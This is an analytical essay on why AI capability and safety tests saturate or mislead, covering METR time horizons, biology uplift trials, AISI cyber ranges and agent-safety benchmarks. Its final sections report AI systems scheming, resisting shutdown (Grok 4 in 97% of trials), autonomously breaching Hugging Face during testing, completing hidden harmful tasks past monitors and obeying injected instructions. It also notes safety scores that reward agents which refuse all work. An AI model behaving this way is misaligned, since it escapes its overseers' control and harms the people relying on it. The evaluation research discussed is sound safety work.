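METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, because the failures show where its ability ends. By early 2026, the best models failed few of its tasks. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers anything from about half a day's work to more than a week's. According to Understanding AI, David Rein, also of METR, stressed that the organisation was serious when it called the measurement "extremely noisy".

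METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded set of tasks nearly saturated. With so few failures left, small choices in the analysis affect the estimates more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake whose correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. The correction lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

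In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The model's horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert reports that only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer.

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and used more open-ended and much longer tasks. Its title also describes these capabilities as ones that "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

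The longer tasks let METR measure time horizons again, but the human times for them are partly estimates. If those times were off by a factor of 2.3, the figure in ErnestScribbler's analysis, a 40-hour horizon could be between 17 and 92 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would go from 40-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks in a little over seven months. Three human attempts at a 160-hour task would cost $48,000 at $100 an hour, and each would take a person about a month. A benchmark maker would have to start collecting these attempts well before it needed them to test a model.

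### Robots can't run faster than real time

Even short physical tasks can be expensive to test. Suppose a robot needs two minutes to put a cup in a cupboard, and a person needs one minute to put everything back for the next attempt. Testing one control program 1,000 times would occupy the robot and the person for 50 hours. The robot's parts also wear out, and a bad program can break the cup or the robot.

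A simulator avoids most of this time and expense because it can reset a scene instantly and run many copies at once. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tested whether simulated results predict real ones. They recreated real robot set-ups in software and ran the same control programs in both. Programs that did better in simulation generally did better on real robots, so a simulator can help choose between them. This doesn't establish that a 90% success rate in simulation means 90% in a real kitchen. Simulators also handle rigid objects such as cups better than cloth, liquids or food, which much housework and care work involves.

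Tests on physical robots are hard to repeat in another laboratory. Two laboratories can buy the same robot arm and still differ in lighting, camera angle or the friction of the table. They can standardise the objects and measure their positions, but then the test shows only how well the robot performs with that one arrangement.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) lets conditions differ between laboratories. Evaluators at seven institutions used the same type of robot but chose their own tasks and scenes. Each evaluator ran two control programs on the same task, without knowing which was which, and judged which did better. Because both programs faced the same conditions, the laboratories didn't have to match one another. The project collected more than 600 such comparisons of seven programs, or about 29 for each possible pair. Pooling them gives a ranking, but most pairs couldn't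 be ranked reliably from their own comparisons alone. The method also doesn't show whether the best program is good enough to use.

### Simulated customers, students and patients

Tests of social skill are scarce, and most use a language model in place of a person. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, one model plays a customer with hidden instructions, such as to exchange a particular item, and the agent has to find out what the customer wants. Simulated customers cost little, are available at any hour and can repeat the same conversation with every agent.

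*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated customers with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. Changing the model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, more than the difference between many competing agents. The simulated customers also made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. More conversations with the same simulated customer wouldn't correct these errors.

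The mismatch can be much larger in health care. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. When language models simulated the patients, the figure was 60.7%.

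The simulation therefore showed a little over half of the drop from 94.9%. Real participants often left out important symptoms or didn't act on correct suggestions, while simulated participants did so less often. The models in the experiment, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the result is strong evidence that success with a simulated patient doesn't guarantee success with a real one.

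Teaching is also hard to simulate because a language model playing a beginner usually knows the material already, so its correct answer at the end of a lesson doesn't show that the lesson worked. A test with real students would need many of them. Suppose one AI tutor raises exam marks by a tenth of a standard deviation more than another, a small but useful difference. Detecting it 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level would take about 1,570 students per tutor, and the researchers would have to wait until the exam.

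In negotiation tests, the simulated partner has nothing at stake. A model trained to be agreeable may accept an offer that a person would refuse if the cost came out of their own pay. Hiring people for short negotiations is affordable, but real stakes and a relationship that lasts for months are harder to provide.

### Letting models write the tests

People's time is the largest expense, so an obvious way to save money is to have a model write the items. del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, tried this for jobs in management, business and finance, and computing. They started with 2,058 core duties from the US government's list of occupations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the materials and tools each duty requires. The researchers kept only the duties that a model could do with text and data alone, without tools such as a browser, and that could feasibly be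 tested in a remote exam. That left 149 duties, or 7%.

For each duty, a model wrote the instructions, invented materials such as company accounts, produced an answer key and wrote a program to grade the answers. The program then graded the key, and if the key didn't get full marks, the model rewrote both. Claude produced exams that passed all the checks for 83% of the duties, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78% and OpenAI's o3 for 16%. The researchers had developed the process with Claude, which probably helped it.

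These checks can catch an exam that contradicts itself, but not one that is consistently wrong. If the model gets a tax rule wrong, the same error can appear in both the answer key and the grading program. One rejected exam was supposed to test whether a programmer could correct errors, but it asked candidates to report whether their own work had passed. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler say they can't rule out similar faults in the exams they kept.

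The average score rose from 40.5% for models released in 2024 to 66.5% for those released in 2025. Much of this rise may come from following the required answer format. The four 2024 models failed to give a valid answer 34% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the 2025 models. Invalid answers seem to have counted as zero, since GPT-4o failed to give a valid answer on 49% of the exams and had a median score of zero. Counting only valid answers would give averages of roughly 62% and 70% and reduce the gain from 26 points to about 8.

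Models may do better on exams they wrote themselves. On the 13 duties for which all three models had written valid exams, o3 scored 43% on its own exams, while Claude scored 26% on them and Gemini 21%. But o3 also slightly outscored Claude on Claude's exams, and the models ranked in a similar order whichever one had written the questions. The method looks promising for cheaply comparing models on simple office work.

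It is less useful for the kinds of work that lack tests. One management duty is to evaluate accounting staff and decide on promotions and dismissals. Models averaged 80% on the exams for this duty without dealing with any employees.

METR's November update included a harder version of the same idea, in which models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. It adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Models may soon be able to help design tests, but an expert still has to decide which designs are worth using.

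### Using fewer items, or getting more from each

Testers can also save by running only the items that distinguish between models. An item that every model passes adds nothing to a comparison, and two items that the same models pass are partly redundant. In *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues used earlier models' results to choose 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, from which they could estimate a model's full score with an average error of about two percentage points.

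This works best where testing is already cheap, because it requires results from many models on the full set. A new model with unusual strengths may also not fit the pattern of earlier ones. Nor does it reduce the cost of building the items. In the worked comparison, running 20 of the 100 projects would cut the cost of testing each further model from $660,000 to $132,000, but the makers would still have paid $1.6 million to write the projects, build the environments and collect the baseline.

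Scoring intermediate steps gives more information about each attempt at a long task. TheAgentCompany divides tasks into checkpoints, such as finding the right file or asking the right colleague. An agent earns up to half of the marks for the checkpoints it reaches and the other half only if it finishes the whole task. The score can therefore distinguish an agent that failed at the last step from one that never started.

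But five checkpoints in one project give less information than five separate projects, because an agent that passes one checkpoint is more likely to pass the others. If the correlation between checkpoints in the same project is 0.5, five of them give as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent results. Scoring five checkpoints in each of 100 projects would then cut the margin of error from 9.8 points to 7.6, whereas 500 separate projects would cut it to 4.4. Checkpoints also favour agents that work in the order the test's makers expected, so an agent that finds a better route can score lower.

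## Tests of dangerous knowledge and skill in biology and cybersecurity

Before releasing a model, a developer may need to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's computers. Letting people try would be too dangerous, so testers use substitutes, such as virology questions or small hacking puzzles, that are easy enough to run on every new model. The best models have saturated most of these tests. More informative tests, such as trials in a working laboratory or attacks on well-defended networks, are scarce.

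### What a biology test can rule out

In June 2025, Epoch AI examined eight AI companies' tests for biological risk. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) found that automatically graded question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Developers used three of these benchmarks most often. WMDP has multiple-choice questions that often resemble a science quiz, and its makers designed it to support research on making models forget hazardous information. LAB-Bench covers general research skills. In one part, the model must find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, although someone planning harm could look up the correct version. The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, which often takes practical know-how that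 is hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts on such questions, according to METR (2026).

By mid-2025 models had largely saturated WMDP and LAB-Bench. Scores on the virology test could still rise, and Ho and Berg consider it by far the most informative of the three. But they doubt that even a score higher than the experts' means an amateur could make a weapon with the model's help.

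A knowledge test measures only what the model knows. A low score is reassuring, because a model without that knowledge can't help a novice much. But a novice with a knowledgeable model may still fail, because they also have to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers, carry out delicate work by hand, and get equipment and materials.

A hypothetical example shows how failing a knowledge test can be much stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model could bring a novice through a dangerous project. Suppose also that 99% of models that could do this would pass the test, as would 50% of models that couldn't. If the new model fails, the chance falls to about 0.2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 18%. If 95% of the models that couldn't help the novice would pass, as may happen once most models know a lot of biology, a pass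 raises the chance only to about 10.4%.

A low score is reassuring only if it reflects the most the model can do. A model that refuses to answer questions about viruses will also score badly, and someone might later get around the refusals.

### A trial in a working laboratory

Uplift trials address the real question more directly because they measure what people achieve with a model's help. The cheap ones take place at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial of this kind that used eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. Novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests, and 47 others with programming experience did the longer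 coding tasks. The effect is large, but the trial measured it on the same kind of test that models had already mastered.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in a physical laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in summer 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that represent steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments.

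Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who was in which group.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | Ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 |
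| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | p = 0.059 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | p = 0.025 |
| Estimated success on a typical task, from all tasks combined | 1.4 times the internet-only rate | | 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 |

People with AI did no better on the main outcome than people without it. The combined estimate suggests a modest benefit, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. People with AI also got further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

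The trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%. The result is evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but it provides little evidence on whether there was a small one.

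Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. That fits the view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by watching and doing. But the AI's advice was also often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials in a planning step that needed only a computer, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people started the hands-on work with a plan that could succeed, and 12 of them succeeded.

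That makes the success rate at the hands-on stage as high as 41%, instead of the 21% the original count implied. The people who planned correctly may also have been better at hands-on work, so the others might not have matched them even with better advice. Still, bad advice explains part of the disappointing result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the models people use now.

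Part of the team works at SecureBio, which makes the Virology Capabilities Test and so has an interest in showing that a model's knowledge matters. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), SecureBio scientists argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on people's inexperience in the laboratory as a barrier. One result of the trial supports them. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, which the trial's designers had expected novices to find hard without a teacher.

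Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the trial's internet group and 27% of its AI group would finish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. They also said that if a later trial found a fivefold benefit, they would associate it with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A result of that size would therefore have an interpretation that people agreed on beforehand, which few benchmark scores have.

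### From hacking puzzles to simulated networks

Cybersecurity has had more tests than biology, and models have saturated them faster. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A program grades the attempt by comparing the player's answer with the flag, as easily as it would grade a maths answer. Vanschoren's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), an external study for the European Commission, called cybersecurity testing "a quite mature field" when biological and chemical tests were still emerging.

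That maturity didn't keep the tests useful for long. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has a set of expert-level capture-the-flag exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. David Slater, co-founder of the AI security firm Armadin, said his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late 2025 his team considered those tests "totally saturated". Slater has a product to promote, but GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench supports his claim.

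AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, as METR does for software. By spring 2026, it had to limit each model to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task, because without the limit the models succeeded too often for it to calculate an estimate. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take people eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the limit makes the estimates understate what the models can do. The limit keeps scores comparable across models, which helps in following a trend but not in judging the danger.

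This kind of exercise tests one skill at a time, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out an attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would take about 20 hours to complete it.

| Range | What the agent faces | Results |
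|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small company network with weak defences | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts; a newer version of it: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A network with industrial equipment, also undefended | First Mythos Preview version: none; newer version: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security, and no route in that the builders planted | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: every completed run |

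With ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck. The average number of steps completed gave AISI more information. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16, though Opus 4.6 never completed all 32.

AISI warned in April that cyber ranges without defences would soon stop separating the strongest models, and it built harder ones with the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that the two models had beaten the hardest of these, Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at it, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time, so the range can't show which of the two Astra models is the better attacker.

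According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Twelve successes in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of about 74%. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the model a head start, so a criminal using the public version against a company with a good security team would face a harder task. Even so, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

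In April, AISI described plans to test AI next on ranges with active monitoring, software that detects intruders, and defenders who respond during the attack. AISI also intends to track how AI performs in security tests of real systems, whose owners can give permission. Testers in biology have nothing equivalent. A cyber range is software, so its builders can reset it, copy it, and use a program to record whether the attack worked. About eight months passed between the first model finishing AISI's range The Last Ones and two models beating a harder one, while Active Site needed a team of four for over a year to set up and run one trial.

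### Why few decisive tests exist

Money is a smaller obstacle than the last two paragraphs might suggest. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Rerunning a benchmark on the next model costs very little, but that advantage matters less if models beat the benchmark within months. One of the trial's organisers writes in the METR post that the main shortage is skilled staff, especially people who can manage the operations. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio calls itself one of the few organisations doing this work.

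Such a trial also takes longer than the days or few weeks that companies usually have between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while this one was running. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks for the models in between. That works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A company that has published a model's weights (the files needed to run it) can't take them back.

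Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge is riskier than publishing one on tax advice or graphic design. A good troubleshooting question has an answer that would help somebody in the laboratory, so publishing it with the answer key gives that help to every reader and every future model trained on the text. The makers therefore have the strongest reason to keep their best questions secret. Ho and Berg accept that this justifies some secrecy, but they found that companies also left out details that would help nobody build a weapon.

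Their example is a trial in which Anthropic compared people planning with Claude Opus 4 to people using only the internet. The internet group scored 25%, and the model card set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that score, or 125%. The card didn't state the highest possible score, so a reader can't tell whether any group could have reached the threshold. Yet Ho and Berg found that Anthropic reported more about its biological tests than any other company. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which no developer's report met a common set of reporting standards for chemical and biological tests.

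Secrecy makes the shortage of tests look worse than it is, because a count of public benchmarks leaves out the private ones. It also adds to the shortage, because a company that can't see a rival's test has to build its own, and nobody learns how one company's model would do on another's test. Ho and Berg give the example of OpenAI's o4-mini, which was about as capable overall as Claude Opus 4 but has no published result on Anthropic's trial.

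Even with plenty of money and no secrecy, testers could only approximate the event they care about. The Active Site trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory, didn't require participants to obtain materials, and let them practise the steps separately, all of which could make novices look more capable than they would be on their own. But a determined person might keep trying for longer than the trial's eight weeks and learn to use the models better. In the trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

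Trials with experts would be even harder to run. METR notes that teams of trained biologists are difficult to recruit, that success in new research is harder to define than success at a standard procedure, and that the work would need closer oversight. Yet AI might make the most difference to such teams because, although they have less to learn, they could attempt more.

### What developers conclude when their tests run out

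In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had designed these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic described the step as precautionary and provisional. It didn't say that Claude Opus 4 was such a model, only that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

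Other developers reasoned the same way. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. While models were failing the knowledge tests, companies could cite the low scores to justify releasing them without special protections. When the scores rose, the companies lost that argument and had no other that was as easy to produce, so they based their case for release on the safeguards instead.

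Ho and Berg think Anthropic was largely justified, even though they don't consider the tests strong evidence of danger. These views are compatible because the possible harm is very large and a low-quality test can't rule it out. Precaution also has drawbacks. Filters block some legitimate scientific questions, and good filters take months to build, which is why METR advises companies to start before a trial shows the need. The approach also depends on companies running tests, because they take precautions when the results can't rule out danger. In June 2025, Ho and Berg could find no published information on biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

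*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* is more sceptical. The 2024 paper argues that policy should prioritise realistic, properly controlled experiments and precise accounts of how a model would increase physical harm, and should not require assessments that lack validity or rigour. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that uplift studies would be the strongest evidence but defends benchmarks as a useful level below them. Both positions allow for a cheap test as a first filter. They disagree about how much a company or government should do based on a high score alone, and on that question the argument about what a pass can show supports the more sceptical position.

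Amazon tried to reach a firmer conclusion than "can't rule it out". In its study, people with limited scientific training wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used a model from the start, another had only public tools, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. Amazon had defined in advance who counted as a non-expert and what counted as a material improvement.

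By one measure, the model gave instructions at an expert's level in several of the four areas. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. A knowledge test would have flagged much more, because it counts expert answers even when a search engine already provides them. The study informed Amazon's decisions about safeguards and release. However, it graded written plans and did not test the practical obstacles to carrying them out. Most of its authors also work or worked for Amazon, whose model they were judging.

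### What outsiders can check

Public benchmarks are only part of the testing. Governments can use classified knowledge of real threats in their tests, and US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models, according to Constantin. Such tests can inform officials and company safety teams even if the results stay secret, but scientists, customers and citizens may know no more than before.

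The amount AISI discloses about its evaluations has varied. Raconteur reported earlier that AISI had evaluated 22 models without naming them and had published only two detailed evaluations. For Zero Energy, AISI named the models, including one that failed, published a paper and stated that the safeguards were off. Readers can check whether the conclusions follow from those facts, but without access to the range they can't repeat the attack or judge for themselves whether the range's defences resemble a real company's.

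Independent testers can examine a model more directly than readers can, but they often depend on the developer for access before its release. Ho and Berg would still trust these testers over the companies, which have a reason to test gently or report little because a worrying result brings extra safety work and delay.

The Active Site trial suggests a workable compromise between full publication and full secrecy. Its organisers registered the main outcome before the experiments began and the analysis plan before they knew which group was which, so nobody could switch to a more flattering measure unnoticed. They published the methods and results after a board of specialists considered the risks. They gave the notebooks and conversations to the second team, at SecureBio and RAND, which could then correct the first analysis.

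## Tests of how a model tends to behave, including loss of control

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. For example, a model that can break into a computer network may never do so unless asked. Propensities matter especially for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't correct or stop it.

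A single success can show that a model has an ability, but good behaviour in tests is much weaker evidence that a model tends to behave well. An agent that leaves a company's files alone in 100 tests may still delete them in ordinary use. Deletions may be too rare to appear in the tests, the tests may not have recreated the situation that leads to them, or the agent may behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

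Some tendencies are fairly easy to test. In June 2026 AISI released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose their identity when people ask. It covers text and speech in five languages. This behavior is easy to test because the question comes up naturally in conversation and testers can ask it as often as they like. Attempts to escape human oversight are much harder to study because nobody wants to provoke one on a real system.

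The testing itself can be risky. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. The breach shows that models can behave this way, but one incident gives little idea of how often they would. Some testers also told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models.

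### What the usual benchmarks leave out

The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities that could contribute to large-scale harm. In August 2025, researchers compared this list with 194,955 questions from six benchmarks that developers often cite in model cards. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each question with the capabilities and propensities it tested. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate itself or do AI research.

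On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, and 31.2% tested whether performance is reliable. A question could count towards both. The hallucination figure is generous because a wrong answer to an ordinary factual question counted as a hallucination even if the model lacked the knowledge.

Only 844 questions (0.4%) had any connection to loss of control. Of these, 813 were labeled "misalignment with human intent". Most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories, often with questions from MMLU's philosophy exams, and a model that answers them correctly can still lie to its user.

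These results depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. MMLU supplied 59% of the questions, and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplied 30%. The study counted 115,700 questions for MMLU, about eight times the number in its actual test, so most probably come from the accompanying practice and training files. The other four benchmarks were Humanity's Last Exam, TruthfulQA and two collections of reasoning questions. Exams like these would not normally include a self-replication task. The study is good evidence of what the commonly reported tests omit, but it doesn't show that no tests of loss of control exist.

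Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a "tendency to deploy harmfully", which is implausible for an exam of academic questions. But this error makes the zeros more believable, because a labeller that assigned categories so freely would probably have flagged at least a few questions on self-replication if the six benchmarks had contained any.

The omission matters partly because companies and regulators look to existing benchmarks for evidence of compliance. For example, INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria, and its partners built a framework that uses 27 existing benchmarks to evaluate models against the EU's AI Act.

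### Tests of an agent's own tendencies

More specialised tests do cover loss of control. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour published between April 2023 and March 2026, six of which focus on autonomy and human control. One of these, *PropensityBench* (2025), gives models access to dangerous tools and records whether they use them.

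| Benchmark | What it tests | Scale or result |
|---|---|---|
| RepliBench | Whether agents are able to copy themselves to other computers | 86 tasks |
| AgentMisalignment | Avoiding oversight, resisting shutdown and seeking power | More capable agents behaved worse on average |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether agents can complete a hidden harmful task while appearing harmless | Also tests systems that monitor the agents |
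| *PropensityBench* | Choosing dangerous tools | 5,874 scenarios |
| Scheming Propensity | Protecting itself or its goals, and acquiring resources | Rates varied greatly with the situation |
| Shutdown Resistance | Interfering with an attempt to shut it down | Over 100,000 trials on 13 models |

There are therefore tests for self-replication and evading oversight, although all six benchmarks date from 2025 or 2026. There are also tests for AI research, including those by METR and Epoch AI. But RepliBench measures what a model can do rather than how it tends to behave, and SHADE-Arena largely does the same. Li and colleagues count only three of the 40 benchmarks as judging an agent's underlying disposition. The others mostly check whether the agent took a prohibited action or caused a bad result.

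The experiments on scheming show how much a tendency depends on the situation. In one setting, agents schemed in 59% of runs, but removing a single tool cut the rate to 3%. Closer oversight sometimes raised the rate of scheming by up to 25%, although one might expect it to do the opposite. Each rate describes a model in a particular situation, not its general propensity to scheme, so a company that wants to predict an agent's behaviour needs to know which situation is closest to its own.

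The same caution applies to the survey's most striking result, that xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 97% of trials. This is strong evidence that Grok 4 readily resisted shutdown under the experiment's conditions, but it doesn't mean that Grok 4 would resist 97% of shutdown attempts in ordinary use.

Most of the 40 benchmarks use conditions much simpler than real work. In 34 of them, agents act in a sandbox, typically with simplified or artificial tools. Another four give agents real tools inside an isolated computing environment, and one uses live systems. A sandbox is the responsible place to test an agent that might do damage. But 26 of the benchmarks also limit agents to a fixed set of tools, so they can't detect a tendency to misuse other tools.

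Li and colleagues argue that simpler environments make agents look safer. They compare two benchmarks: agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of vulnerable tasks on one that uses real tools, while the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time on one that simulates them. The argument is plausible, but this comparison supports it only weakly because the two benchmarks use different tasks and models. A better experiment would run the same agents on the same tasks in both kinds of environment.

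Another weakness is that 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure only safety. An agent that refuses every request, or never does anything, would get a perfect score on many of them. To detect such agents, a benchmark also has to include legitimate tasks and check that agents complete them.

### Do safety benchmarks rank models in the same order?

If different safety benchmarks ranked models in the same order, a company could use any one of them to find the safest model. Li and colleagues tested twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks legal or ethical rules to meet a performance target. A higher score is worse on all four.

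| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 was the worst model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo. The researchers measured the agreement between all four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 if they are random. They report a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94), so they found no evidence that the benchmarks agree.

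The check is small, with only 11 models left after one didn't finish AgentHarm. Ten of the 11 tied at zero on InjecAgent, so in practice the result rests on three rankings. With so little data, W would have to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the check could easily miss moderate agreement. Recalculating W from the published scores, with the standard correction for ties, gives about 0.19, which leads to the same conclusion.

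The AgentDojo scores are a more serious concern. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same kind of attack, yet the reported attack success rate for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues consider the 100% scores genuine, partly because models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But the paper calculates the attack rate as one minus a "security" score. If that score recorded successful attacks instead of blocked ones, the mistake would reverse the results in every workplace, and the rankings would still be consistent. Reversing the AgentDojo scores would raise W to about 0.56, which is statistically significant agreement. Until someone reads the agents' logs to find out whether this happened, the check is weak evidence that safety benchmarks disagree.

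*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, and the three benchmarks ranked the models differently. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what other agents did and judges whether the behaviour was unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the best safety score on AgentHarm, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18 models.

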